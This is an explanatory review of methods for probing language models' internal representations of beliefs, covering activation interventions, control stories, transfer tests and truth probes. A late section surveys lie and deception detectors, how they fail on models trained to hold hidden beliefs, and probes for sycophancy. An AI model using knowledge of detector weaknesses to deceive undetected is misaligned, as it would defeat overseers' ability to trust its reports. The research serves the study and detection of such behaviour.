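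They tested the protection against copying on a 3-billion-parameter model. The text states that Ben thinks the cup is blue and that Anna knows it is red, and the model has to complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is" with "blue". The model tended to name the real colour instead, so it was right only 28% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing randomly between the two colours. In a version with only one colour, where copying is enough, it scored 94%. A researcher who had used only that version might have concluded that the model understands beliefs about beliefs.

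In another test, Steele and colleagues made sight conflict with a stated belief. The text first states that a character believes an object is one colour, and someone then paints it another. They gave 80 items to GPT-4o mini:

| What happens after the text states the belief | Expected answer | Frequency of that answer |
|---|---|---|
| The character sees the painting | new colour | 91% |
| The character does not see the painting | stated colour | 84% |
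| The character sees it, and the text then repeats the stated belief | stated colour | 100% |

A model that always named the last colour would fail in the second row, and one that always favoured what a character saw over stated beliefs would fail in the third. The test measured only GPT-4o mini's answers, because its activations are not public, and the researchers did not repeat the test on an open model.

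### Where the model chooses between belief and reality

The study's central experiments use texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". These texts state the belief outright, so the model doesn't have to infer it, but it does have to distinguish the colour Anna believes the cup to be from its real colour.

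Steele and colleagues' linear probe perfectly distinguished colour words in the belief clause from those in the reality clause. They used a grouped split, and control probes with shuffled labels scored near chance. Someone relying on these usual checks might conclude that the model marks the colour as a belief and uses the mark when it answers.

Their interventions contradict the second part of that conclusion. Using only questions about Anna's belief, they had found the directions that control which colour the model names. Copying activations along these directions from one text into another changed answers about reality 89–95% as effectively as answers about belief. If the directions contained a tag meaning "this is a belief", the copying should have affected answers about belief much more. The result held at five depths in the 7-billion-parameter model, and also when the researchers replaced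 colours with materials.

The probe and intervention results are compatible. The probe shows that information about the type of clause is present at the colour word, and Steele and colleagues say the same. But the part of the activations that determines the answer contains the colour without the clause type. The perfect probe score therefore did not show how the model distinguishes belief from reality.

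They found the choice between the two at the end of the question. To separate the choice from the colour itself, they used a third colour. Suppose the model is about to answer "red" to a question about the cup. The researchers take another text, which states that someone believes a hat is green, and copy a few directions from the end of its question to the end of the question about the cup. There are three possible results:

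- If the directions have no influence, the answer remains red.
- If they carry a colour, it becomes green.
- If they carry an instruction to answer according to the belief, it becomes blue, the colour that Anna believes the cup to be.

The answer always became blue, never green. A different set of directions had the opposite effect, changing answers about belief to answers about reality. Using the wrong set produced at most 28% of the right set's effect, just below the 30% limit the researchers had fixed before testing models outside the Qwen family.

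Copying activations can also produce effects that play no part in a model's normal processing. Steele and colleagues therefore removed the directions during ordinary runs. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief directions reduced accuracy on belief questions from 95.6% to 0%, and removing the matching reality directions reduced accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2.2%. Removing random directions made almost no difference.

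The belief directions also work with "reckons" and "is convinced", so they don't just detect the word "believes", though they might still detect a class of similar verbs. They also may not be specific to belief, since the model only has to choose which of two clauses the question refers to. A companion paper by the same group supports this broader interpretation, reporting that models use a similar mechanism for fiction, hypothetical situations and other times.

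Steele and colleagues state several limits:

- They ran the interventions only on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and used few templates.
- They ran the clause probe and the change of verb on only one model.
- With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, only one of five samples of stories met their accuracy requirements for both belief and reality questions. With the 14-billion-parameter model, all five did.
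- Copying the belief directions into a question that the model already answered according to the belief should have changed nothing. In the Qwen models, it sometimes disrupted the answer.
- The stories don't test whether a model can predict what someone will do because of a belief.

They also did not locate the step at which a model infers a belief from what a character saw. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) examined stories that state whether one character can observe another. They found evidence that the model marks the sentence about visibility and later uses the mark to retrieve information about the observed character and update the observer's beliefs.

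### Stories without minds

Another kind of control keeps the logic of a false-belief story but replaces the belief with a non-mental record, such as a label. Suppose Noor's pitcher is labeled "oat milk", and her coworker swaps the milk without changing the label. The label is now out of date in the same way as Noor's belief. A probe that classifies "According to the label, the pitcher contains oat milk" as well as it classifies statements about Noor's belief may be detecting outdated information in general.

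Psychologists have long used outdated photographs for this purpose. *On Emergent Social World Models* (February 2026) adapts the idea for language models, using GPT-5 to write 100 stories of each of 14 types, based on materials from brain-imaging studies. In one control story, a bus company changes its timetable while old printed schedules are still in circulation, and the question is what the printed schedule shows. Other controls describe people's clothes or pose a question about a hidden physical cause, such as why a bottle shattered in a freezer. A difference that remains after all these controls can't be due only to outdated information, the mention of people or hidden causes in general.

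One set of stories goes further by using each story in both conditions. In one, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch shows him an offer of 1 euro, and he rejects it. One question is about what Ben believes, and the control question is about how much money he will have. The conditions can still be distinguished by the wording of the question, because only one version contains the word "believes".

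The researchers looked for units, individual numbers in a model's activations, whose values differed most between the mental-state stories and the controls. This did not involve training probes. They then zeroed the units that differed most, up to 1% of all units, and measured the effect on other tests. For comparison, they zeroed an equal number of the units that differed least. They used 20 models and eight ways of selecting units.

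Zeroing the selected units reduced accuracy on theory-of-mind tests. The average drop was 0.25 on the scale of the statistical analysis, but this was only 0.06 more than with the comparison units, so most of the drop was not specific to the selected units. The difference was larger with the set that includes false beliefs and printed schedules, where accuracy fell by 0.34, or 0.27 more than with the comparison units. Accuracy also fell on tests of indirect and non-literal language, which the researchers take as tentative evidence that models use shared mechanisms for understanding minds and what speakers mean.

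A further test on 13 of the models makes the link to minds less clear. It included a task with no characters, about which box contains which object. For most ways of selecting units, zeroing the selected units harmed this task more than the theory-of-mind tests. The units may therefore help the model keep track of things. This would not be surprising, because in a typical false-belief story somebody moves an object, while in the schedule story only a departure time changes. A better control story would have as many changes to follow as the false-belief story.

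Earlier work with fewer stories had found no specific effect. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) selected units in 11 language models by comparing their activity on 10 false-belief stories and 10 stories about outdated photographs. Zeroing these units reduced theory-of-mind accuracy no more than zeroing random ones. Zeroing units selected by comparing hard and easy arithmetic reduced it more. With only 20 stories and thousands of units, many units will respond differently to the two sets because of accidental features of the stories.

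Even when a difference exists, it may be small. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) compared questions about false beliefs with questions about false photographs and found a separation of 0.15 standard deviations in the most selective units, compared with 1.39 between sentences and lists of meaningless words. A smaller separation is expected because the two kinds of question are far more alike than sentences and nonsense, but a slight remaining difference in wording could account for much of the 0.15.

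A probe that succeeds on both Noor and the label can't be used to detect minds. The model may still represent Noor's belief, since a false belief is a kind of outdated record and a model might use one mechanism for both.

### What rewriting can't remove

Rewriting a story to remove one cue often adds another. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, note that some altered stories contain words such as "yet" and "confusingly", which hint at how to judge the situation. Even a seemingly harmless addition can mislead. Readers told that Sam can't smell or taste what is in a closed bag may wonder why the writer mentioned this and conclude that she has to rely on the label.

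Altered stories can also be harder for reasons unrelated to reasoning about minds. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people also did worse on altered stories, though still better than language models. They recommend adding control conditions for the extra demands and measuring human accuracy instead of assuming it is perfect.

A probe's low score on a rewritten story therefore has two possible explanations. In the crossed version of Noor's story, a model has to combine the coworker's remark with the fact that the café has only two milks. If a probe fails on those items, it may have relied on "does not see", or the model may never have inferred what Noor believes. Asking the model directly what Noor believes helps distinguish the two. If the model answers correctly and the probe still fails, the probe is more likely at fault.

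A crossed design also produces many versions of a story without making the stories more varied. The 32 items about Noor all describe the same café, swap and remark. A hundred scenarios built the same way would yield 3,200 items, but a probe could still learn a pattern that holds only in stories with two options where someone replaces one thing with another.

Some cues can't be removed because they are the evidence for the belief. If a story doesn't mention anything that Noor sees, hears or otherwise learns, there is no correct answer about what she believes. Researchers can replace "does not see" with a trip to the storeroom or a coworker's remark, but some combination of features in the text must still determine the label. In the crossed story, that combination is s·r·m, which a model could in principle compute without representing a belief. Adding more kinds of evidence, such as a receipt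 or the taste of the coffee, makes this shortcut more complicated. A shortcut that handled all of them correctly would be hard to distinguish from the rule that people believe whatever they last had good evidence for.

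## Transfer to other datasets and prompts

In a transfer test, a researcher trains a probe on one dataset and tests it, without retraining, on a dataset built differently. If the probe depends on a cue found only in its training data, its accuracy will fall, even if nobody has thought of that cue. A transfer test therefore needs less guesswork than rewriting stories, which requires the researcher to guess which cues the probe might be using.

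### Transfer and retraining

Suppose a probe trained on dataset A has weights w_A and constant b_A. In a transfer test, the researcher computes σ(w_A · x + b_A) for the texts in dataset B and compares the results with B's labels. Retraining instead fits new values, w_B and b_B, to dataset B. High accuracy after retraining shows only that the label is linearly decodable in both datasets. The two probes may use different information. For example, one might rely on "does not see" and the other on a character's exit from the kitchen.

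Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, used a second dataset in this weaker way. They built GridToM, a set of 1,296 short videos with text about two agents in a small grid world. One agent enters a room and either leaves the door open or closes it, which determines whether that agent can see the other change rooms. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on each attention head of LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that processes video and text. They then repeated the experiment on MMToM-QA, a benchmark with 134 videos of people searching for objects at home. They selected suitable examples by hand from its 300 questions about beliefs and trained new probes on them.

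Li and colleagues present the second experiment as evidence that their probing method generalises. It is, but no single probe had to work on both datasets. Zhu and colleagues also trained new probes when they moved from BigToM to ToMi. Li and colleagues report that many heads were accurate on GridToM, but they show the accuracies for both datasets only as heat maps, without numbers in the text.

A transfer test would have been particularly useful for GridToM. In its false-belief examples, the positive cases used the video from the protagonist's perspective, with everything beyond the closed door masked, while the negative cases used the full video. A probe could tell them apart by detecting the mask. MMToM-QA has no such video pairs, so a probe that relied on the mask would have failed on that dataset.

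### Reading a transfer table

With several datasets, researchers can train a probe on each and test it on all of them. Imagine three sets of stories like Noor's:

- In the sight stories, the last sentence says that the character sees or does not see the change.
- In the absence stories, the character is either in the room or in the storeroom during the change, and the text doesn't mention seeing.
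- In the remark stories, a coworker's remark reverses what the character believes in half of the cases, as in the crossed version of Noor's story.

The accuracies for the protagonist label might be as follows (all figures are invented):

| Trained on | Tested on sight | Tested on absence | Tested on remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 92% | 57% | 50% |
| Absence | 83% | 88% | 50% |
| Remark | 81% | 79% | 84% |

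The diagonal, from 92% to 84%, gives each probe's accuracy on new stories from its own dataset, which helps to interpret the other scores in the same column. A probe trained on the remark stories reaches 84% on them, so the activations for those stories must contain information that predicts the label. The two scores of 50% in that column are what one would expect from probes that don't use the remark, and can't be due to a lack of usable information.

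The sight probe scores highest on the diagonal but transfers worst, so it probably depends on the wording of the sight stories. The remark probe is the best candidate for a belief probe because it loses only a few points elsewhere, even though it scores lowest on the diagonal. A researcher who reported only the diagonal would have preferred the sight probe.

The table is also asymmetric, with the absence probe scoring 83% on the sight stories but the sight probe scoring only 57% on the absence stories. If the two datasets had nothing in common, both scores would be low. A likely explanation is that the sight stories contain both an easy cue and a more general signal, and that training favoured the easy cue. The absence stories lack that cue, so the absence probe had to use the general signal, which both datasets contain.

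To keep the table fair, the researcher must also choose the layer or attention head using the training dataset alone.

### What exists for beliefs

No published study appears to have trained a belief probe on one story dataset and tested it unchanged on another. Bortoletto and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments used a single dataset and suggest repeating them on others.

The closest result comes from Steele and colleagues, who found overlap between the directions that control answers about stated beliefs and those that control answers about inferred beliefs. In models without instruction tuning, each set of directions worked well on the other kind of belief, even though the two sets of eight had only about three directions in common. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, directions found with inferred beliefs were 89% as effective on stated ones, but directions found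 with stated beliefs were only 47% as effective on inferred ones. Steele and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning adds something specific to the representation of inferred beliefs. They generated both kinds of text from their own templates and ended both with the same question about a colour, so this is a much easier test than transfer to another benchmark.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its answers. Bortoletto and colleagues computed one from questions about what characters believe, given what they saw. They then applied it to questions about what characters will do, and about what characters must believe, given what they did. On questions about inferring beliefs from actions, Llama-2-13B-chat answered both the true-belief and the false-belief version of a story correctly in 31% of cases without the vector and 87% with it.

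This is a large effect, but all three kinds of question use the same stories, and the reported layer and strength of the vector differ between tasks. In Llama-2-13B, the vector also raised accuracy from 52% to 85% on control stories in which nothing relevant changes, such as one where a musician starts playing while Noor makes the drink. The vector may therefore steer the model towards correct answers in general rather than towards the character's perspective.

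*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train small models, rather than probes, on theory-of-mind benchmarks. The models improved on the benchmarks they trained on but not on others. Training on the false-belief questions in a benchmark called FANToM reduced accuracy by 2.1% on questions that required a list as the answer, even though they were about the same texts. If a whole model can learn patterns this specific to one benchmark, a linear probe might too.

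### Four changes to the prompt

A new prompt is a smaller change than a new dataset. Bortoletto and colleagues tested four variations on their original prompt, in which a story about Noor precedes the statement "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk". They expected the first two in this table to lower accuracy and the other two to raise it:

| Variation | Change to the prompt | Protagonist probes | Oracle probes |
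|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ten random tokens before the statement | generally lower | still high |
| Misleading | A statement from another story at the end, such as "The water valve is closed" | lower in all models | about 95% |
| Time specification | "In the end" before the statement | no improvement, generally lower | still high |
| Initial belief | The story says what Noor believes before the swap | higher | still high |

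Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that models represent the omniscient perspective robustly, but that their representations of other people's beliefs are brittle. Van Duijn and colleagues repeat this interpretation in their textbook and describe the brittle representations as the internal counterpart of the brittleness found in behavioural tests.

The same results could arise if the probe were brittle and the representation were not. Bortoletto and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the probes for each prompt. If they kept the original ones, accuracy could have fallen just because the new prompt shifted the activations. Suppose a new prompt adds the same vector c to the activations for every item. The probe's score then changes from w · x + b to

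w · (x + c) + b = (w · x + b) + w · c.

Every score moves by the same amount, w · c, so the order of the scores stays the same, and so does the AUROC, which depends only on that order. But if the shift is large enough, all the scores end up on the same side of zero, and accuracy falls to 50%. Adjusting b alone would repair the probe.

If Bortoletto and colleagues did retrain the probes, lower accuracy means that the label was harder to decode at the final token, though it may still have been available elsewhere. In their example of the misleading prompt, the statement about Noor comes before the sentence about the water valve, so the final token belongs to the water valve sentence. That sentence comes too late to affect the activations at the end of the statement about Noor, which are the same as with the original prompt. The lower accuracy therefore shows only that the label was harder to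 decode at the end of an unrelated sentence. This argument doesn't apply to the random tokens or to "In the end", which come before the statement and could change how the model processes it.

The oracle probes read the same final token and stayed accurate, which supports Bortoletto and colleagues' interpretation. But they may have held up better partly because they started out more accurate. If a probe's scores for true and false statements follow two equally wide normal distributions, its accuracy is Φ(d/2), where d is the distance between their means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An oracle probe with d = 6 is right 99.9% of the time, and a protagonist probe with d = 1.68 is right 80% of the time. If a new prompt halves both distances, the oracle probe falls to 93% and the protagonist probe to 66%, so the protagonist probe looks less robust even though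 both lost the same proportion of their signal.

The improvement from revealing Noor's initial belief is also ambiguous. Revealing the belief may help the model represent it, but it also adds a sentence that matches one of the two test statements almost word for word. That match and whether she saw the swap together determine the protagonist label.

Testing both the original and a retrained probe on each new prompt would help to separate the explanations:

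| Original probe | Retrained probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| accurate | accurate | The signal is still there, in much the same direction |
| inaccurate | accurate | The signal has moved, or the retrained probe uses another one |
| inaccurate | inaccurate | The signal is weaker at this token, or no longer linear |

Even the last result wouldn't show that the model had lost track of the belief, unless probes at other tokens failed too.

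### Truth probes and negation

Researchers have done far more transfer tests on truth probes, which classify statements as true or false. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated an earlier experiment with LLaMA 30B, using statements about seven topics, such as animals, cities and companies. They trained small neural networks on the activations for six topics and tested them on the seventh. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the held-out topic and the layer.

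This could easily pass for evidence of a general representation of truth. But the datasets contained few negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann also tested the probes on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun":

| Tested on | Final layer | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts, after further training | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |

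The probes still performed close to chance after further training that included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in even slightly more general contexts.

Accuracy below 50% is more informative here than chance accuracy would have been, because it suggests that the probes detected something that was still present in the negated sentences but now predicted the wrong label. One candidate is whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together in a true sentence, regardless of the "not". A belief probe could fail in the same way. If its training stories included only characters who see the change, it could learn to detect whether a statement matches the final state of the world. It would then get nearly every label wrong on stories where the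 characters miss the change.

Later studies found that the failure isn't universal. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* argues that transfer to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe, although it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that transfer also depends on the layer. Probes trained on simple affirmative statements separated true ones from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, the same probes ranked false negated statements above true ones almost every time (AUROC near 0), but in the middle layers they worked on both affirmative and negated statements. Testing only on affirmative statements would not have shown which layers' probes transfer to negated ones.

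Besides negation, a change of task can also keep a probe from transferring. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tested truth probes on several question-answering tasks and found that they mostly failed to transfer, except between similar tasks, such as three sets of factual questions. However, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) shows that such failures don't rule out a general truth direction, because a probe trained on several domains together can find one even when probes trained on single domains don't transfer to each other. A probe trained on one domain can give a lot of weight to a cue specific to that domain. Joint training discourages this because the same cue may reduce accuracy in another domain.

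For beliefs, researchers could therefore train a probe on two of the three invented story datasets and test it on the remaining one.

### Truth or likelihood?

Truth probes may also respond to properties other than truth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then used them to study models playing historical characters such as Darwin. They compared falsehoods the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with falsehoods the character would have rejected.

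Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play the characters. This raised the probe scores of falsehoods those characters believe by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They conclude that this kind of role-play changes a model's output more than what it represents as true. They retrained the probes for the fine-tuned models, since fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction. When they only changed the prompt, they used the original probe, so that part tests whether the probe transfers.

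In a footnote, Sturgeon and colleagues warn that the probes may track coherence or the likelihood of a statement rather than belief. They also found that, for all 15 historical characters, a prompt describing the character lowered scores less for falsehoods the character believed than for falsehoods the character rejected. A probe that tracks likelihood could give the same result, because a sentence about the aether is more likely in a text by Darwin. Sturgeon and colleagues reply that such probes generalise well to other kinds of statement. That is only partly reassuring, since true statements are often more likely in other datasets too.

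Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, set truth against likelihood and two other properties:

- In the likelihood test, the prompt contains questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so a wrong answer to the next question becomes more likely than the right one.
- In the persona test, the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
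- In the compliance test, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The correct answer is in round brackets, and the wrong one is in square brackets.

Eight published probes for truth, lying or deception each failed at least one of three tests. A new linear probe trained on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three. The other probes were also linear, so their failures seem to have come more from the training data than from the type of probe.

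Cooney (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that probes that work across many models may not work on a new kind of lie. Across 31 open-weight models, activation probes detected prompted lies better in more capable models, but the probes' accuracy dropped sharply on 13 models that had learned hidden beliefs through training.

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tried to improve transfer by restricting the directions probes can use. They averaged a model's activations as it played each of several characters, such as a whistleblower or a flatterer, and found the three directions along which these averages varied most. Probes limited to those directions transferred better between most pairs of ten datasets about deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Some did worse on the dataset they were trained on, which would be expected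 if the discarded directions contained cues specific to that dataset.

### Shared shortcuts and changes of format

Successful transfer rules out only cues that the two datasets don't share, and datasets from different research groups may still share some. BigToM and ToMi, for example, both imitate the Sally–Anne test. A probe for the oracle label could therefore transfer between them by detecting the last-mentioned option, and a probe for the protagonist label could transfer by combining two cues.

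A test dataset that reverses the suspected cue is better than one that only removes it. A probe that relies on the cue will score about 50% when the cue is absent, but a probe could also score 50% because the model doesn't represent the belief in those stories. If the cue points to the wrong answer, the probe that relies on it will score well below 50%, as Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did on negated facts.

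Failed transfer is just as hard to interpret, because datasets also differ in format. BigToM's stories are short paragraphs, the ToMi stories that Zhu and colleagues used have numbered sentences, and other datasets consist of dialogue. Sturgeon and colleagues found that chat formatting alone can shift a probe's scores, so they compared groups of statements instead of relying on raw scores.

Researchers can measure the effect of format by putting the training stories into the format of the test dataset. For example, they could number the sentences in new stories like Noor's and test the original probe on them. If the probe fails, the change of format is enough to explain a failure on ToMi. If it succeeds on these stories but fails on ToMi, the cause is more likely to be the content, such as ToMi's distractors or its characters who miss events by leaving the room.
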